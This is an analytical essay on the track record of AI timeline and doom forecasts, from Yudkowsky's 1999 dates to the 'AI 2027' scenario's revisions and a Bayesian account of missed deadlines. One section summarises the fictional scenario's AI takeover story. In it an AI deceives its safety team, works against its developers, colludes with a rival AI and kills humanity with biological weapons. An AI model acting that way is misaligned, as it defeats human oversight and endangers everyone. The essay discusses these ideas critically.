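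*Is rushing friendly AI our best hope of preventing grey goo*, a satirical post on the Effective Altruism Forum, turns the 30% into a forecast of at least a 70% chance of extinction from nanotechnology. Yudkowsky did not say how much of the 70% came from nanowar, but the reading is natural because nanowar is the only danger the quoted passage names.

*The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 1999), which he revised over the next two years, set out how to build a seed AI before nanoweapons destroyed the world, as he expected them to if nobody intervened. He wanted the AI by 2010, and preferably by 2005, but said this was a target and not the most likely date. If progress continued at its current rate, he expected AI in 2020. He gave nanotechnology a 95% chance of arriving between 2002 and 2020, and a 65% chance of arriving between 2007 and 2015. He had put the median at 2012 but now thought it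 might be 2010 or earlier.

Yudkowsky helped found the Singularity Institute in July 2000 to carry out a version of this plan. By October, the institute had published a "best guess" on its website that its AI would surpass humans between 2005 and 2020, "probably around 2008 or 2010". It warned that this was only a guess and depended heavily on funding.

A reader who had followed his writing recalled earlier dates of 2035 and 2025, and asked what had changed. Yudkowsky answered in January 2001, in *Re: What's in store for 2008?*, that he had worked out how to build the AI himself on a cluster of ordinary computers. He had also cut his estimate of the computing power it needed by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000. Brain cells fire only about 200 times a second, and he reasoned that the brain needs so many of them mainly to make up for their slowness. If computers double in speed every two years,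 needing $k$ times less power brings the date forward by

$$2\log_2 k \text{ years},$$

which is 20 to 27 years for his range. Applied to the 2021 date, that meant powerful enough machines already existed and only the software was missing. His timeline now depended on his confidence in his own design. He thought even 2025 "ridiculously far beyond" the expected date, though he kept 2020 as the end of his range.

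| Text | Predicted event | Date | What it foretold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vinge, 1993 | Technology for superhuman intelligence | 2023 | A capability, with the end of the human era to follow |
| Yudkowsky, 1996–2001 | Computers match the brain's processing power | 2021 | A capability |
| Yudkowsky's message quoted by den Otter, 1999 | Nanotechnological war | Before 2015 | Doom |
| The same message | Seed AI surpasses humans | 2020 | Rescue, if humanity lasted that long |
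| Yudkowsky's plan, 1999–2001 | Seed AI, as a target | 2005–2010 | Rescue |
| Singularity Institute's website, 2000 | The institute's own AI surpasses humans | 2005–2020, probably 2008 or 2010 | Rescue |

Neither the war nor the rescue happened. The institute did not build such an AI, and by the end of 2020 nobody had the atom-by-atom technology that Yudkowsky feared. The technology's absence counts heavily against his 95% range, which left only a 5% chance that it would arrive before or after that range.

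Others on the same mailing list expected a longer wait. *Re: Eliezer S. Yudkowsky's whopper*, from October 2000, placed the Singularity after 2020 but said it would be surprising if it had not come by 2050.

### From building AI to warning about it

In 2000 the Singularity Institute said on its website that superhuman machines built to its own design would be friendly to humanity, and that the institute would not exist if its staff thought otherwise. Over the next few years Yudkowsky concluded that he had badly underestimated how hard it would be to make such a machine safe. In 2005 he had still not given up on building one, and was describing the brilliant programmers he would need for a very small team.

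The institute gradually turned to research on how to control a superhuman AI, and in 2013 it became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). By 2022 Yudkowsky wrote that humanity would almost certainly fail to control such an AI and could only hope to "die with dignity". MIRI has since mostly worked to persuade governments and the public that the development of superintelligence must stop.

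In 1999, den Otter told Yudkowsky that he was overestimating nanotechnology and underestimating superhuman minds. He compared a contest between the two to God against "monkeys with fancy toys". Den Otter was willing to do almost anything to delay the Singularity, and wanted to move to Mars in the meantime. Yudkowsky eventually came to support delaying it too.

Yudkowsky has disowned his early forecasts. A note on his website asks readers to treat anything he wrote in 2001 or earlier as the work of a different person with the same name. He was more specific in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (Yudkowsky, 2021), an essay in dialogue form, where he quotes the dates 2020 and 2015, attributes them to "a certain teenaged futurist" and calls that person "plainly and simply wrong".

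In the essay, he also attacks the method behind his 2021 date. He begins with the roboticist Hans Moravec, who in 1988 projected human-level AI for about 2010, and goes on to others who estimated how much computation a brain or evolution uses and then predicted the year computers would match it. This is a retraction, because he names his prediction, admits that it failed and rejects the method.

One of Yudkowsky's excuses does not hold up, however. He writes that expecting probability distributions from a forecaster in 1999 would be anachronistic, because almost nobody used them then. But in *The Plan to Singularity* he gave 95% and 65% ranges for nanotechnology and wrote that people should express beliefs "in curves and probabilities, not scalars and certainties."

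### Garfinkel's case against deference

Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, argued in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (Garfinkel, 2022) that this history should affect how people treat Yudkowsky's current warnings. He disagreed with readers who adopted Yudkowsky's near-certainty of doom because Yudkowsky had thought about the subject longer than almost anyone. Garfinkel considered the risk serious, but put the chance that misaligned AI would cause an existential catastrophe this century at a low to middle single-digit percentage. He advised people to give Yudkowsky's estimates no more weight than those of any other smart person who had spent a long time on the question.

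Garfinkel's clearest examples were nanotechnology, which Yudkowsky had once expected "no later than 2010", and the AI that the institute had expected by about the same year. He saw a pattern of dramatic, overconfident predictions, and thought the nanotechnology forecast closely resembled the current one about AI.

Garfinkel also included Yudkowsky's 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson. Yudkowsky imagined a small team with modest computers that would have a few deep insights and write a program able to rewrite itself, "a brain in a box in a basement." Hanson put more weight on computing power and on the knowledge fed into the machine. Garfinkel judged that progress since then, which has required enormous amounts of computing power and data, fits Hanson's view better. He admitted that Hanson had also made a poor choice in praising Cyc, a project to code common sense into a computer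 by hand.

Garfinkel called his examples cherry-picked and said that a full survey would make Yudkowsky look better. His critics still thought the selection unfair. One compared the 1999 forecast to a silly high-school essay, and pointed out that Yudkowsky had disowned it and that the institute had labelled its date a guess. Garfinkel replied that few teenagers conclude that a technology will probably kill everyone within about a decade and then start an organisation to prevent it. Yudkowsky's age is a fair excuse for the forecasts of 1999, but a weaker one for the 2005 plan, when he was about 25.

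In the 2021 essay, Yudkowsky publicly took into account the dates he had got wrong, though he said little about what the nanotechnology scare should have taught him about his present fears. Garfinkel therefore had weaker grounds for writing that, as far as he knew, Yudkowsky had never publicly taken these misses into account.

The AI researcher Richard Ngo, commenting under Garfinkel's post, agreed that Yudkowsky was overconfident but objected that a mixed record was "the price of entry" for someone opening up a new subject. Most people avoid such a record by never making a large claim. Ngo recommended taking the direction of Yudkowsky's views seriously and discounting the exact probabilities.

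Rohin Shah, who also works on AI safety, answered that the probabilities matter to anyone allocating money. If the chance that AI kills everyone is $p$, work to prevent extinction by a pandemic makes a lasting difference only in the other $1-p$ of cases. At a $p$ of 50%, the value of that work halves. At 99.99%, a figure Shah had heard attributed to Yudkowsky, it falls by a factor of 10,000. Ngo guessed that Yudkowsky's real figure was nearer 95%, which would still reduce the value by a factor of 20.

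Shah is right that a funder can't follow Yudkowsky's direction and ignore his number. But Yudkowsky's early predictions are better evidence about his confidence than about his present argument. In 1999 he was wrong about how soon two technologies would arrive, and he expected one of them to save the world. Those dates did not test whether a superintelligence would be controllable.

Some of Yudkowsky's later forecasts have done better. In 2021 he gave a chance of more than 16% that an AI would be able to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who expected smoother progress, said 8%. Models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores in July 2025. Yudkowsky deserves credit for giving the higher number, but neither had said it would probably happen.

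### What studies of old AI forecasts found

In *How We're Predicting AI* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala tried to judge such forecasts in bulk. Researchers at the Singularity Institute had collected 257 predictions about AI from literature going back to the 1950s. Of these, 95 gave a usable date for a machine with human-level abilities, and Armstrong and Sotala reduced each to a single median year.

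Armstrong and Sotala tested two old jokes about AI forecasting. The first is that forecasters always expect AI just before their own deaths, in time to be saved by it. The data did not support this. The second is that AI is always 15 to 25 years away, and this was the most common prediction among both experts and non-experts. The predictions widely contradicted one another, and the newer ones looked much like those that had already failed. The researchers concluded that expertise did not help in predicting when AI would arrive.

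That conclusion rested partly on a mistake. In 2016 Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a project that studies AI forecasts, noticed that the published data had no column separating experts from non-experts. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that they had misread a column recording how each prediction was made, in which "expert authority" was one of the methods. The error invalidates the comparison between experts and others but does not affect the cluster at 15 to 25 years.

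Muehlhauser (2016) gave another reason for caution. Luke Muehlhauser, a former head of MIRI, was working for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, and he went back to the original sources for many of the best-known predictions. He also sorted 65 forecasts from the collection by who had made them:

| Group | Forecasts |
|---|---|
| AI scientists writing before 1971 | 5 |
| Futurists who knew one another from the 1990s, many through mailing lists | 18 |
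| People interviewed by one blogger in 2011–2012 | 23 |
| Others | 29 |

These figures add up to 75, but the last should probably be 19, which would make the total 65. The first three groups make 46, or 71% of 65, which matches his statement that they account for about 70%. With either figure, a large share of the data came from people close to those who collected it. A search by machine-learning researchers might have found quite different dates, and Muehlhauser warned against drawing strong conclusions from the pattern.

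He also found that some famous failed predictions differ from their reputation when read in the original. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky as promising a machine with average human intelligence "in from three to eight years". Minsky denied saying it and wrote a long rebuttal, and the article contains other errors, such as calling Alan Turing "Ronald". Herbert Simon did write in 1960 that machines would be able to do any human work within twenty years, but in the same passage he expected people to keep many jobs because they would be relatively better at them.

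Other early forecasts were as bold as their reputation. In 1962, the British mathematician I. J. Good predicted that machines would begin designing better machines in 1978, 16 years later, setting off an "explosion" in science. By 1970 he had moved the arrival of an "ultraintelligent machine" to about 1994, 24 years away, give or take ten years.

Not all computer scientists agreed with Good and Minsky. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, 27% expected human-level AI within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years, and 42% in more than 50. By the end of 2022, only those who had said more than 50 years had not been proved wrong.

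Muehlhauser found that most AI researchers had learned from the early failures and stopped predicting dates for human-level machines after about 1973. He collected only three such forecasts from 1971 to 1992, all made by extrapolating the growth of computing power until it matched the brain's. Vinge and the young Yudkowsky later dated the Singularity in much the same way.

### The dates still open

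Forecasters have since refined this method. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, used several comparisons with biology to estimate how much computation it would take to train a "transformative" AI. Her report gave a 10% chance of such an AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100, according to *Biological Anchors*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten. In 2022 she moved her median to 2040. These dates are for a capability rather than a catastrophe, as are the timelines of Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote "AI 2027".

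Yudkowsky objected to Cotra's method in his 2021 essay and called naming particular years "a cognitively harmful sort of activity". He conceded only that he behaved like someone whose median fell well before 2050. In February 2024 he told the *Guardian* that humanity's remaining time looked "more like five years than 50 years", and that it could be two or ten. He described this as a rough sense that he gave only under pressure. The two years have passed, and the five would end in February 2029 and the ten in 2034.

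In January 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan announced a bet with Yudkowsky on whether unaligned AI would end the world before 1 January 2030. Caplan agreed to pay $100 immediately, and Yudkowsky must pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if the world has not ended by then. They agreed that the world has not ended if biological humans are still living on the Earth's surface.

Caplan pays Yudkowsky in advance because someone who expects the world to end gains nothing from an ordinary bet on it. If Yudkowsky is right, nobody will be alive to pay him or to spend the money. This way he can use the money while the world lasts, and he has to repay it only if he is wrong. Harold Camping's followers had the same reason in 2011 to prefer a little money immediately to much more later.

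The odds look like an even bet, but the thirteen-year wait complicates them. Let $q$ be the chance that AI ends the world in time, and $\delta$ the value in 2017 of an inflation-adjusted dollar due in 2030. Yudkowsky breaks even if

$$100 = \delta\,(1-q)\times 200, \qquad\text{so}\qquad q = 1-\frac{1}{2\delta}.$$

If he doesn't mind waiting, $\delta$ is 1 and $q$ is 50%. If he could otherwise have borrowed at 3% above inflation, $\delta$ is about 0.68 and $q$ is only 27%. The bet amounts to a loan at about 5.5% a year above inflation that he doesn't have to repay if everyone is dead. So it doesn't show that he thought doom by 2030 was as likely as not, and $100 is too little to reveal much about anyone's beliefs.

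*Biological Anchors* describes Yudkowsky as not entirely serious about the odds. Caplan was known for winning his public bets, and Yudkowsky asked him to mention in the announcement that another motive for the bet was to exploit this talent to keep the world from ending.

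## What happened to the date in "AI 2027"?

"AI 2027", a scenario published in April 2025, describes AIs overtaking people at every kind of mental work in 2027. In one of its two endings, an AI kills almost everyone in mid-2030. The year 2027 has not begun, so the forecasters have not yet missed that date, but they have already moved their dates several times, first later and then earlier.

*AI 2027* (2025) follows a fictional American company called OpenBrain. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who founded the AI Futures Project, wrote the scenario with Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, turned their material into a story.

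### The story month by month

OpenBrain builds AIs mainly to speed up AI research, so its staff use each model to help build the next one. The last column shows how much faster the company improves its algorithms with AI than without it, where the story gives a figure.

| Date in the story | What happens | Speed |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-2025 | Companies sell AI agents that are impressive but unreliable | – |
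| Late 2025 | OpenBrain builds the largest data centres ever | – |
| Early 2026 | Agent-1 takes over routine coding | 1.5× |
| Mid-2026 | China's leaders begin to nationalise AI research | – |
| Late 2026 | Junior programmers struggle to find work, and 10,000 people protest in Washington | – |
| January 2027 | OpenBrain keeps Agent-2 secret, partly because it might be able to survive on its own if it escaped | 3× |
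| February | China steals Agent-2 | – |
| March | Agent-3 codes better than any human | 4× |
| April | The safety team cannot tell whether Agent-3 has become more honest or better at lying | – |
| May | The President's advisers agree that AGI is probably imminent | – |
| June | Most of OpenBrain's human researchers have nothing useful left to do | 10× |
| July | OpenBrain announces AGI and releases a cheaper version of Agent-3 | – |
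| August | US officials ask for a plan to attack Chinese data centres | 25× |
| September | Agent-4 surpasses every human at AI research, and staff find signs that it is working against them | 50× |
| October | A whistleblower tells the press | – |

Kokotajlo and colleagues based the first two years of the story on existing trends in computing power, algorithms and test scores. They warned that their forecast for 2027 was much less certain, and that AIs might improve up to five times faster or slower than it described.

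In October 2027 a committee of officials and executives must decide whether to keep using Agent-4. In the "race" ending, they keep using it. OpenBrain has a superintelligence by December, the economy booms, and governments follow the AI's advice because the advice is so good. In 2029 the American and Chinese AIs negotiate a joint successor. Both countries believe it will serve humanity, but it serves the AIs, and in mid-2030 it kills people with biological weapons because they are in its way. In the "slowdown" ending, the committee votes 6–4 for caution. Researchers catch Agent-4 lying, shut it down and build models whose reasoning they can read. People stay in control, although a small group of them holds enormous power.

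In the race ending, the people who warned about AI have become "the butt of jokes" by 2028, because none of the disasters they predicted has happened, and some of them admit that they were wrong. In fact the AI is waiting until it is sure to win. A peaceful 2028 therefore wouldn't do much to reassure anyone who finds this plausible. But events could still show the scenario to be wrong before 2030, because so much of it would be impossible to miss. By the end of 2028, for example, the AI-run factories are making a million robots a month.

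### What the forecasters believed in April 2025

Kokotajlo published an earlier scenario, "What 2026 Looks Like", in August 2021, describing the next five years of AI year by year. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* concedes that it got many things wrong, but credits it with foreseeing AIs that reason step by step, training runs costing $100 million and sweeping controls on chip exports, all more than a year before ChatGPT. The earlier scenario also covered propaganda written by AI, which one of the *AI 2027* team, quoted by the AI blog Second Thoughts, acknowledged "hasn't been as effective as feared". Kokotajlo had meant to continue the story to AGI and beyond but "chickened out", as he put it when *AI 2027* appeared on LessWrong.

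Kokotajlo and his colleagues began drafting *AI 2027* in January 2024, when his median for AGI was 2027. Lifland said in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the story's dates roughly matched that median. By the time they published it, Kokotajlo's median had moved to 2028, and 2027 was only his mode, the single most likely year. On launch day, Alexander wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that the team "sort of" did not expect things to move this fast. He explained that they had kept 2027 because it was still Kokotajlo's mode and because changing it "would be annoying".

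Others on the project expected a longer wait. Lifland's median was 2031. FutureSearch, a forecasting company that worked on the timeline behind the story, expected superhuman coders to take about three times as long as the AI Futures forecasters predicted.

Critics therefore complained that the title and the story promoted a date that the forecasters did not believe in. They have a good deal of evidence. The introduction called the scenario the team's "best guess" and said that its goal was predictive accuracy. A box in the text described the AIs' progress over 2027 as "roughly our median guess". That phrase seems to refer to how fast the AIs improve once they can do most of an engineer's job, but a reader could easily take it as a median for the date. The team did not add a note to the introduction saying that 2027 had been their mode and that their medians were "somewhat longer" until November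 2025.

Lifland replied on AXRP that a vague story is more likely to be true, but a detailed one is more useful, even if it is unlikely. A detailed story also needs a year, and the most likely year is a sensible choice. This is a good reason to set the story in 2027, but a weaker reason to put that year in the title, which was the only part of the forecast that many people would ever see. Kokotajlo and colleagues knew in April 2025 that more than half of their lead forecaster's probability lay outside 2027, and they could have printed the median forecasts under the title.

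### The slow months of 2025

In August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5, which many users found disappointing. Two days later David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, wrote on X that "the Doomer narratives were wrong". He argued that those narratives had one model improving itself and racing ahead of the others, whereas the leading models had stayed close together. This was an early verdict on "AI 2027", since OpenBrain's AIs do not take over its research until 2027 in the scenario. But he was right that the leading models had stayed close, as the forecasters later conceded.

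Many people who worried about AI agreed that progress had been slower than they expected and moved their dates back. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), from the AI safety group Redwood Research, is one example. It estimates that if the length of tasks AIs can complete with 80% reliability doubled every 170 days, AIs would manage month-long tasks in about four years. It suggests that automation might substantially speed up AI research, but only around then.

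In October the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the obstacle for AI agents was "actually making it work". FutureSearch quoted him six months after the launch of "AI 2027" to support what it called the "Not-So-Fast Thesis". Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* disputed an even bolder forecast, from the AI company Anthropic, and expected it to be "clearly falsified by the middle of 2027". It estimated that AIs might make research engineering about twice as fast by early 2027.

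Kokotajlo moved his dates too. In November he wrote that things were going "somewhat slower" than in the scenario, and that he now said "around 2030, lots of uncertainty though". The AI Futures Project later published his and Lifland's earlier medians in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*:

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median for AGI | Lifland's median for AGI |
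|---|---|---|
| 2018 | About 2070 | – |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022 | 2029, then 2027 | 2050 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July–August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

AGI here means an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all mental tasks. The forecasters reconstructed some of the oldest figures from answers to slightly different questions. In the table, Kokotajlo's median moves earlier by about 43 years between 2018 and the end of 2022, and later by only two and a half years in the nine months after the 2025 launch.

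The forecasters stayed worried about AI even as their dates changed. In January 2026, a LessWrong reader asked them whether their estimate of the chance of catastrophe had changed too. One answered that, over several years, bad news about governance and good news about technical safety had roughly cancelled out.

### The headlines of January 2026

At the end of 2025 the group released a new mathematical model of AI progress, with a website where visitors could change the assumptions. Newspapers treated it as a retreat. The *Guardian* reported that a leading AI expert had delayed his timeline for AI's "possible destruction of humanity". The newspaper said the new forecast moved autonomous coding from 2027 to the early 2030s and put superintelligence at about 2034.

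The AI Futures Project objected that the press had compared two different kinds of number. The old date, 2027, was a mode, while the new dates came from running the model with every setting at its median value. Journalists had also presented the new dates as Kokotajlo's view, although the website used Lifland's settings by default. Kokotajlo's median for AGI had moved by two and a half years, not the roughly seven that the headlines suggested.

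The complaint is correct. The headline also conflated superintelligence with extinction, although the two are more than two years apart in the race ending and the other ending has no extinction. But the group admitted that it had not reported its old medians or its new mode very prominently, so a journalist would have had to search for the figures to make a fair comparison. It changed the website's default settings to Kokotajlo's and wrote to each publication. Only one replied, and it denied that its article contained any error.

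### How the forecasters grade themselves

In February 2026, the AI Futures Project graded its own predictions for 2025 in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. Where the scenario gave a number, the group calculated how fast the real world was moving compared with the scenario, with 1 meaning on schedule and 0.5 meaning half as fast. The overall result was about 0.65.

A pace can be turned into a date. If the story began at $t_0$ and reaches some event at $s$, then at a constant pace $m$ the real event should come at

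$$t = t_0 + \frac{s-t_0}{m}.$$

OpenBrain's superhuman coder arrives in March 2027, 23 months after publication. At a pace of 0.65 that takes 35 months. Applying the formula to two of the story's milestones gives these dates:

| Pace | Superhuman coder (March 2027 in the story) | Superintelligence (December 2027 in the story) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | March 2028 | May 2029 |
| 0.75 | November 2027 | November 2028 |
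| 0.90 | Late May 2027 | Spring 2028 |

The forecasters expected growth in computing power and research staff to slow, which in their model delayed the period from full automation of coding to superintelligence until mid-2028 to mid-2030.

They also graded claims that had no number attached, and added the middle of 2026 in an August update. The main results were these:

| Prediction | What the forecasters found | Result |
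|---|---|---|
| AI agents impress people but are unreliable | Broadly accurate | Hit |
| The leading company's revenue runs at $18 billion a year | OpenAI reached about $20 billion | Hit |
| Early 2026 is the time of "coding automation" | "Very on-point" | Hit |
| China's best models are about six months behind | About seven months | Hit |
| The leading company is worth $500 billion by June 2025 | OpenAI got there in October | Late |
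| By mid-2025 AIs solve 85% of a standard set of software bugs | The best score was 74.5% | Miss |
| The leader is 3–9 months ahead of its rivals | 0–2 months | Miss |
| China merges its AI projects in mid-2026 | No sign of it | Miss |
| The leader is secure against top criminal hackers by mid-2026 | Anthropic and OpenAI are not | Miss |
| More of the public names AI as a major problem | The chosen survey shows no rise | Miss |

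Other forecasters made some of the same mistakes. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analysed a survey from the start of 2025. The respondents expected a score of 88% on the software test by the end of the year, but the actual score was 81%. They also underestimated the AI companies' revenue by about half.

Few people in this history have marked their own predictions in such detail. The forecasters averaged their results by category because seven of the fifteen predictions concerned computing power and would otherwise have dominated the result. This was not the most flattering method available. Averaging the individual predictions would have given a pace of 0.75, and taking their median would have given 0.84.

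Still, the overall grade depends heavily on choices like this one. For example, the same growth in the length of coding tasks that AIs can complete was 1.04 times the scenario's pace when measured against one curve from the forecasters' 2025 model, but only 0.66 times against the curve they originally published. The published curve contained an error that they corrected in December 2025.

The lowest score, 17%, was for "uplift", the amount by which AI speeds up AI research, and it caused an argument on Second Thoughts. One of the forecasters replied that the score was so low mostly because the team had since lowered its estimate of uplift at the start. That is still an error, but more about early 2025 than about the speed of change since. A reader of the original post also objected that the forecasters had said the leading company was less than two months ahead without naming it, and doubted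 that any company was ahead overall.

In July Lifland and Kokotajlo added a note to the post raising the pace to about 0.75, because more data had come in. The August update gave a range of 0.7 to 0.9. That range is not strictly comparable with February's 0.65, because the forecasters had by then dropped some older predictions from the calculation. These included the software test prediction that had clearly missed in 2025, but also predictions about computing power, most of which had been on pace.

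### Back towards 2027

By spring 2026, the forecasters had started moving their dates earlier again. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, published on 2 April, Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's moved by a similar amount. An automated coder is an AI so good that a company would rather dismiss all its software engineers than stop using AI to write code. This milestone is somewhat weaker than the superhuman coder that appears in March 2027 in the story, so it should arrive sooner, and comparing the two dates directly understates the delay.

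By August there were three forecasters, as Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, reported:

| Forecaster | 10% chance of an automated coder by | 50% by | 90% by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

They had added two ways of estimating the date, one from the AI companies' revenue and one from how much AI speeds up their programmers. The second has a simple version. Suppose AI makes programmers $u$ times as productive, so that $u-1$ is the gain. Kokotajlo guessed that $u$ was 2, that the gain doubled every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to $u = 20$. The time left is then

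$$5\log_2\frac{20-1}{2-1} \approx 21 \text{ months},$$

which leads to May 2028. The answer is very sensitive to the first guess. Kokotajlo took 1.04 as roughly the lowest plausible value for $u$, from a study by METR, a research group that measures what AIs can do. Starting from there, the same sum takes 44 months and ends in 2030.

Kokotajlo was struck that all three methods gave him nearly the same date. Their agreement is weaker support for that date than it seems, because he chose the settings for all three. The AI Futures Project warned that its forecasters might have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views, although they had tried not to look at the results while choosing settings.

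Three months later they moved again, and much further. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that AI alone was therefore speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, probably by taking 80% of the doubling on a multiplicative scale:

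$$2^{0.8} \approx 1.74.$$

They reckoned this was five months ahead of the scenario. Nine months earlier, uplift had received the worst grade of any item. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of that much acceleration by November.

All the forecasters now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, assuming nobody deliberately slows progress. They define this as an AI that a company would prefer to a team of the best human researchers working without AI. In the story, it arrives in August 2027. Their estimates of the chance of full AGI before 2028 range from 35% to 65%. Kokotajlo held a similar view in 2024, when he began writing the story.

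The new forecast relies most on METR's report. METR would not have been surprised by any speed-up from 1.3 to 3 times, and applying the same 80% to those figures gives an AI contribution of 1.2 to 2.4. Lifland and colleagues published within days because they thought the subject urgent, and warned that their modelling might contain errors. They tried to work out why the August model had failed but reached no firm conclusion. They had overestimated the speed of progress in early 2025 and underestimated it in the summer of 2026, so their next correction could be in either direction.

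### How 2026 changed the argument

By the autumn it was much harder to claim that the people worried about AI had exaggerated its progress. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with AI progress over the previous 18 months. Superforecasters, who have an excellent record on geopolitical questions, and the general public had underestimated it the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. The heads of AI companies were mostly a little too optimistic, and what they promised in six months took six to eighteen months. Todd counted his own forecast from March 2025 among those that were too slow.

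*Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes how the METR report then led several people to bring their dates forward. Patel, who had heard Karpathy's doubts a year earlier, now expected superintelligence by 2030. Paul Christiano, the safety researcher who had expected smoother progress than Yudkowsky, called for a pause and said that AIs could take over within six to twelve months, which would mean between May and November 2027. Because he said only that a takeover was possible, a 2027 without one would not prove him wrong.

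Mowshowitz also found many people who remained sceptical. One was Karthik Tadepalli, who had written an explanation of the METR report that largely confirmed its findings, but had second thoughts within weeks. In *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) accepts that AI research is speeding up but doesn't think this is much evidence about superintelligence. An AI might become superhuman at AI research and still need data from other fields that is slow to collect. People who expect AGI to take decades usually believe something like this, and METR measured nothing that bears on it. Tadepalli also suspects that much of Anthropic's acceleration came from more computing power for experiments.

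His first objection is the stronger one, and it also applies to the original story. In that story, OpenBrain's AI becomes the best AI researcher in the world in August 2027 and better than the best human at everything by December. If he is right, the first date could be nearly correct while the second, which the race ending depends on, is wrong by many years.

### "As fast as is technically feasible"

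In the August update, the AI Futures Project also decided that its forecasts from then on would assume AI development goes "as fast as is technically feasible". They would not apply if, for instance, a government stepped in to slow it down.

The new rule clears up a confusion about political delays. The group's background documents had implied that its dates allowed for them, but the forecasters had not thought much about the matter, and some had been assuming there would be none. Two of them could therefore have agreed about the technology and still given different dates, because one expected new laws and the other ignored them. The group has now edited the old documents to match the new rule and announced the change, but anyone who wants to grade the earlier forecasts will need the earlier wording.

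The condition also lowers the risk of being proved wrong. Suppose a forecaster gives an automated coder a 60% chance by the end of 2027 if nobody slows down, and thinks there is a 30% chance of a slowdown that would rule it out. The chance that it actually arrives by then is

$$0.7 \times 0.6 = 0.42.$$

Under the new rule the forecaster publishes the 60%. If 2028 begins with no automated coder and no slowdown, that counts against the forecast, but nobody can grade it after a real slowdown. It is unclear whether smaller delays would count as a slowdown, such as a company holding back one model for two months of safety tests or a new law delaying a data centre. Strictly speaking, development never goes as fast as is technically feasible, so the forecaster could always say that the conditions had not been met. Tetlock heard this from political experts as one of their defences.

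In November Lifland and colleagues used a looser condition, that there be no "substantial deliberate slowdown". This is easier to check, because a two-month delay to one model would hardly qualify, but they did not say how large a slowdown would have to be to count as substantial.

The group is also trying to bring about an international agreement on AI development, which it proposed in July 2026 in "AI 2040: Plan A". The year 2040 belongs to the plan and is not a new forecast; the group's November forecasts are for 2027. The November post calls for an industry-wide pause, followed by an agreement of this kind. If governments and companies take the advice, the forecast for 2027 will never be tested. That would not make the forecast dishonest, since people make such forecasts in the hope that someone will act on them, but it would leave Kokotajlo and his critics free to go on believing what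 they believe now.

The forecasters already have most of what they need to prevent this. While working on Plan A, they changed their model so it can estimate how much a limit on computing power would delay each milestone. They could publish a list of the delays that count, and how many months each would add, before the end of 2027.

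## How much should a missed date change one's mind?

A missed date should count heavily against a forecaster who was nearly sure of it, and only a little against one who thought it less likely than not. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for changing a belief in the light of evidence, puts figures on this. For two rival views $A$ and $B$, and evidence $E$, it is

$$\frac{P(A\mid E)}{P(B\mid E)}=\frac{P(A)}{P(B)}\times\frac{P(E\mid A)}{P(E\mid B)}.$$

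The left side is the odds on $A$ against $B$ after the evidence, and the first fraction on the right is the odds before it. The last fraction, the likelihood ratio, is the probability of what happened if $A$ is true divided by its probability if $B$ is true.

### Near-certainty and a 40% chance

Suppose that in 2016 one forecaster gave human extinction by November 2026 a 95% chance, and a rival gave it 1%. People survive, which the forecaster had given a 5% chance and the rival 99%. The odds move towards the rival by a factor of

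$$\frac{0.99}{0.05}\approx 20.$$

Suppose a forecaster's view gave a catastrophe a 95% chance of happening by a certain date, and a rival view gave it almost none. If the date passes without the catastrophe, the odds on the forecaster's view should fall by a factor of about 20. A reader who began undecided between the two views should now give the forecaster's about 1 chance in 21. A follower who began at ten to one in its favour should now give it a chance of about one in three, and so can still take it seriously without any mistake in logic. McPherson gave no probability in 2016, but saying he "couldn't imagine" a human being alive in ten years sounds stronger than 95%. At 99.9%, the factor would be nearly 1,000.

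Now suppose that one forecaster gives AGI a 40% chance of arriving by some date, a rival gives it 5%, and it does not arrive. The factor is only

$$\frac{0.95}{0.60}\approx 1.6,$$

which takes an undecided reader from 50% to 39%. Someone who suspects that a coin has two heads gets stronger evidence than this from a single toss that lands heads. If AGI had arrived, the odds would have moved by a factor of eight in the bolder forecaster's favour.

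The AI Futures Project's latest estimates are close to this example. Its forecasters give full AGI before 2028 a chance of 35% to 65%, assuming no deliberate slowdown. If it doesn't arrive by then, the odds should shift by a factor of 1.5 to 2.7 toward a rival who gave it 5%. These factors multiply with repeated misses. If a forecaster gives 40% to each of five successive deadlines and misses them all, the odds shift by a factor of about ten toward a rival who gave each one 5%.

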